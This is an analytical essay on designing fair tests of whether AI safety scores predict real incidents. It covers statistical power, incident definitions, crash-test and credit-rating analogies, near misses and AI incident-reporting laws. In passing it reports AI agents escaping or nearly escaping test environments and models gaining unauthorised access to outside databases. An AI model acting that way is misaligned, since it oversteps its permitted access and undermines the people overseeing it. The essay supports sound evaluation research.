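The researchers first choose a date and save every score published by then, along with its components and the exact version of each model tested. Later revisions to the scores don't count. The researchers also publish their plan for the analysis. If a developer replaces a model halfway through the year, they can stop counting incidents at that point or keep using the old score, as a buyer who relied on it would. Either choice is defensible, but they have to choose before they see any incidents.

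A fair test would then need to define an incident, with rules for dating it and deciding which company is responsible. In the rough comparison of the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 grades with later incidents, changing only the dating rule moved the AUC from 7% to 25%. Severity should be based on facts such as money lost, people injured or records exposed, since MIT's two reviewers often disagreed when judging severity themselves.

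At least two reviewers should apply the definition to each report without seeing the scores, because someone who knows that a company has an F may be readier to blame it for an ambiguous event. Removing company names helps a little, but a lawsuit about ChatGPT is hard to disguise, so the reviewers shouldn't be people who follow the scorecards. A third person can settle disagreements. The researchers should wait several months before closing the record, because some incidents take that long to surface.

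The researchers also need to know how much each company's systems are used, and the right measure depends on the harm. The number of conversations works for harmful chatbot answers, and the number of tasks agents carry out is better for accidental deletions. Developers have most of these figures, but outsiders mostly have to guess them.

Finally, the researchers build two forecasts of incidents. One uses only size, general capability and past incidents, and the other adds the safety score. They fit both to data from one period and compare their accuracy on a later one. In cybersecurity, Bitsight's scores added little to a forecast based on size and sector, and an AI safety score could easily add little too. The simple forecast includes capability because a more capable agent can find more ways out of a test environment. If capability were left out, good scores could appear to cause incidents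 because developers with the most capable agents tend to get good scores.

### How many companies and incidents it would take

The Institute grades only nine companies, so the rank correlation between scores and incident rates has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were a respectable 0.5, the study would fail to detect it nearly four times in five. A study would need about 30 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and about 85 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.3.

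Researchers who followed the same nine companies for ten years would learn each company's incident rate more precisely, but they would still have only nine companies to compare, and these differ in many ways besides their grades.

A study with more companies could divide them into a better-scored group and a worse-scored group and compare incident rates. If the two groups have equal exposure, the number of incidents needed is roughly

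> 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln relative risk)²

where ln is the natural logarithm, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The last column of the table uses the yearly incident rate of 2.35% from Marsh McLennan's insurance claims.

| True relative risk | Incidents needed | Company-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 191 | about 8,100 |
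| 2 | 65 | about 2,800 |
| 3 | 26 | about 1,100 |
| 4.8 | 13 | about 540 |

Detecting a doubled incident rate takes about 65 incidents, or nearly 2,800 company-years of data. Marsh McLennan had roughly 375 incidents when it tested Bitsight's ratings. Nine AI companies with the same incident rate would need about 300 years to produce 65 incidents.

Leading AI developers seem to have incidents more often than that. The Institute listed three that clearly began in the roughly six months between its December grades and its next cutoff for evidence. At that pace, 65 incidents would take about 11 years, and both the companies and the scorecard would probably be very different by then.

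Even 65 incidents may be too few. If only a fifth of the exposure is in the worse-scored group, the number needed rises to about 100. If size, capability and past incidents already explain half of the variation in the scores, the number needed doubles, because only the other half can add anything to the simple forecast. The formula also assumes that the incidents are independent. If one bad update causes 40 failures in a week, they provide much less evidence than 40 independent failures would.

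### Scoring products instead of companies

There are only a few leading developers, but a great many products are built on their models. Suppose an insurer or a software marketplace had scores for 3,000 AI customer service agents, each run by a different business. If 2.35% of them had a serious incident in a year, researchers would have about 70 incidents.

Products are also closer to what a buyer is choosing, since a company grade leaves out each product's own settings and safeguards.

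The main complication is that many products share a model. If m products use each model version, and ρ is the correlation between incidents at two products that share one, the number of incidents needed can rise by a factor of up to

> 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 100 products per version and a correlation of only 0.01, the study might need about twice as many incidents, 130 instead of 65. The researchers can avoid much of this increase by comparing products that run on the same model, since a fault in the model then affects both sides of the comparison. But this would test only how well the score measures a product's own safeguards, not whether it can rank models.

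The researchers would also have to compare products that do similar jobs. Kornilova and colleagues describe a method that could help, developed by Trustible, an AI governance company. A language model writes a short statement of each product's purpose, and another program measures how similar the statements are. The same method can match a product to past incidents. For each incident, the language model writes a statement of purpose that someone could have written before the system went into use. Kornilova and colleagues warn that the language model may describe a purpose wrongly, so people would need to check a sample of the statements.

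Evidence that product scores predict failures would not validate the Institute's company grades, which measure something else. AIUC-1, the standard that one specialist insurer uses to certify AI agents, is closer to a product score, but to test it the insurer would also need loss records from uncertified agents.

### Crash tests and deaths on the road

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, began rating cars in side-impact crash tests in 2003. A 1,500 kg barrier hits the driver's side at 50 km/h, and instruments measure the forces on two dummies and how far the side of the car caves in. The IIHS rates each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

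Teoh and Lund's *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* compared these ratings with deaths in the United States from 2000 to 2009. It studied 72 groups of vehicles, each covering one model over the years in which its rating stayed the same. The data included 357 driver deaths in left-side crashes and about 52.7 million vehicle-years (one vehicle registered for one year).

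| Rating | Driver deaths | Deaths per million vehicle-years | Deaths per 100,000 drivers in left-side crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 150 | 4.4 | 92 |
| Acceptable | 44 | 6.8 | 136 |
| Marginal | 99 | 12.3 | 190 |
| Poor | 64 | 17.1 | 347 |

Using two measures of exposure helps show whether good-rated cars protect their drivers better or just attract more careful ones. Deaths per vehicle-year depend partly on how often people crash, while deaths per crash depend mostly on how well the car protects them. The ratio of death rates between poor-rated and good-rated cars is nearly the same on both measures, at 3.9 and 3.8, so the good-rated cars probably did protect their drivers better. After adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, Teoh and Lund estimated that drivers of good-rated cars were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of poor-rated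 ones.

The study also included only vehicles with standard side airbags for the head and torso. Any buyer can look up whether a car has these airbags, so the 70% measures what the rating adds to that information. Published tests of AI scores include no comparable control.

The study has some weaknesses. Both researchers worked for IIHS, so the institute was checking its own test. For the table, they recalculated each rating without the rear passenger's dummy. With the published ratings, marginal cars had slightly fewer deaths per crash than acceptable ones, even though marginal is the lower rating. Some of the deaths happened before the tests began, so this was not strictly a forecast. The timing matters less for cars than it would for AI, because a car's frame stays the same after it leaves the factory, while a developer can change a chatbot overnight.

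Even poor-rated cars had only one such death for every 58,000 vehicle-years. The rating is still useful, because choosing a better-rated car may cost a buyer very little. An AI score with a tiny positive predictive value could be useful in the same way, provided the buyer has a good alternative.

Even if one test predicts well, the next one from the same organisation may not. IIHS introduced another test in 2012, in which only a quarter of the car's front hits a barrier. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) found that drivers of good-rated cars were only 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of poor-rated ones. One likely reason is that the study included deaths in all frontal crashes, while the test imitates one kind. By the formula above, detecting a 12% difference takes about 1,900 deaths. American crash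 records contain that many, but no record of AI incidents comes close.

The measurements behind a grade can still be useful after most products have reached the top grade. According to *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests*, most measurements were still associated with driver deaths even though at least 75% of the vehicles were already in the "good" range. A car whose side caved in 10 cm less had a 30% lower risk of driver death. AI scorers who publish only letter grades or verbal ratings may be hiding similar differences.

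American researchers can do this work because the government records every fatal crash on public roads, and registration records show how many cars of each model are in use. There is no complete count of the harms AI causes and no public count of how much each AI system is used.

### Credit ratings and defaults

Credit ratings come closer to the test AI scores would need because the rater assigns them before the outcome occurs. S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) took the ratings of 6,815 companies on 1 January 2024 and counted defaults during the year. The 130 defaults give a base rate of 1.91%, close to the incident rate in Marsh McLennan's claims.

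The credit ratings separated risky companies from safer ones far better than security ratings do. The lowest category, CCC/C, contained about 340 companies, or 5% of the total, but 97 of the 130 defaults, or three quarters. In that category, 28% of companies defaulted, while the corresponding rough estimate for the worst band of Bitsight security ratings was 8%.

S&P measures how well its ratings rank companies with a Gini ratio, which is 0 for a random order and 100% for a perfect one. From 1981 to 2024, the ratio averaged 82.9% over one year and 69.2% over seven years, which convert to AUCs of about 91% and 85%. Researchers testing AI scores should therefore state the forecast period, since a score that works for the next few months may be much weaker over several years.

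Even when a score ranks risks accurately, the failure rate at each grade can change from year to year. On average, 2.93% of companies with a B credit rating defaulted within a year, but the share was 0.25% in 2007 and 10.87% in 2009, during the financial crisis. The same could happen with AI safety scores if a new kind of attack suddenly made every system riskier. The ranking might remain accurate while insurers' prices became far too low.

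S&P's results probably look somewhat better than an independent study's would. About 59% of the defaults in 2024 were "distressed exchanges", in which a struggling company gives its lenders less than it promised. S&P counts these as defaults only if it considers the company distressed, so the firm that gave the low rating also helps decide whether the company failed. A test of AI safety scores would avoid this problem if the people classifying failures didn't know the scores.

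In S&P's database, 14.8% of all defaults came from companies that S&P no longer rated when they defaulted. S&P leaves a company out of a year's default rate if it withdrew the company's rating before 1 January of that year. A study of AI safety scores should keep following every system that had a score at the start. Otherwise, a scorer could improve its record by dropping systems that looked likely to fail.

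Still, a missed payment is an unusually clear failure. The lenders notice it immediately and have good reason to complain. S&P also has thousands of companies to compare and 44 years of results. AI scorers have only a few companies and a few years of results, and the company responsible for a failure may be the only one that knows about it.

### Catastrophes and near misses

None of this works for catastrophic failures. A California Assembly committee describes catastrophic risks under the state's advanced AI law as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Even if nine companies went ten years (90 company-years) without such an event, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 90, or about 3.3% per company per year. At that rate, one of the nine would have a catastrophe roughly every three years.

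If catastrophes happened once every 1,000 company-years, showing that badly scored companies had twice the risk would require about 65,000 company-years of data, with about 65 catastrophes. Companies and governments would probably change so much after the first catastrophe that the earlier scores would no longer apply.

A fair test could use near misses instead of serious harms. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) defines near misses as events that could have caused harm but didn't. They are probably much more common than serious harms, so they could provide enough cases within a year or two. Companies already have some of the data needed to identify them. McGregor points out that many collect user complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws without calling them incidents.

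A company with careful monitoring will find more near misses than a careless one, so a simple count could make the safer company look worse. Outsiders could instead examine a random sample of agent sessions at every company, using the same monitoring software and the same definition of a near miss. The resulting rates wouldn't depend on how hard each company looked. The companies would have to agree to this, or a law would have to require it.

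A score that predicts near misses may also not predict catastrophes. Researchers could check whether products with more near misses later cause more ordinary harms, such as deleted data or leaked records. If they do, near misses would be a reasonable guide to ordinary harm, but extending that to catastrophes would still require an argument about causes. An agent's near escape from a test environment may be evidence about the risk of a more serious escape later, but it is very little evidence about whether someone will use a model to help build a biological weapon.

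### What companies have to report, and who can see it

According to Wei and Heim, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025. China's rule concerns illegal content. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

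Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" to national regulators. Wei and Heim described this duty as not yet implemented. In June 2026, McGregor wrote that the EU and California both required reports only for the most serious or safety-critical cases, and that nobody had built the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute this data at scale.

California's law, SB 53, is the most detailed example. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of incident: death or injury from tampering with or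 stealing a model, death or injury from losing control of one, and harm from a catastrophic risk.

These definitions are too narrow for a validation study. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, notes that models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Such an event would meet none of the three definitions if nobody was hurt and the damage was limited. The report also says that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

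The law also requires little detail in the reports. According to its text on Counsel Stack, each report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Reports don't have to include how many people used the system or how many tasks it performed, so researchers couldn't calculate an incident rate from the reports alone.

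The law exempts the reports from public records requests, so researchers can't see them. State officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027, the Office will produce a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information. Readers won't learn which models were involved (CalMatters, 2025), so they can't compare the incidents with anyone's scores. Large developers also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). These summaries are also confidential.

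The rules may soon become broader. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, reports that the governor ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November 2026, ways to expand incident reporting. In Congress, the bill H.R. 9333 would define types of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary reports. McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, which are politically easier to collect. This is a sensible first step, but it could leave out most failures by AI agents, because few of those in the public record involve an attacker.

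Aviation shows how good reporting can become and why it can be hard to use for scoring. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration. At least ten smaller reporting systems supplement the main one.

Overlapping systems also let researchers estimate how many incidents went unrecorded. If one system records 60 incidents, another records 40, and 24 appear in both, the estimated total is 60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100. Together the two systems recorded 76 distinct incidents, so about 24 are missing. This assumes that each system finds incidents independently. If both tend to record the most newsworthy incidents, the true number missing is higher.

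NASA collects voluntary aviation safety reports for the government. It doesn't regulate airlines, and it can promise anonymity and some protection from liability. People report more when they don't expect punishment, but a researcher can't compare an anonymous report with a company's score. Wei and Heim distinguish anonymous systems from confidential ones, in which the recipient knows who sent a report but keeps the name private. A confidential system would suit a validation study much better.

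Researchers could already give California's Office of Emergency Services a list of scores to compare with its incident reports. The Office could publish only the overall result, much as Marsh McLennan tested Bitsight's ratings without sharing its claims data. But under the current definitions, it may receive too few reports for a meaningful comparison. Requiring companies to report near misses and usage figures would help such a study more than access to the existing reports would.
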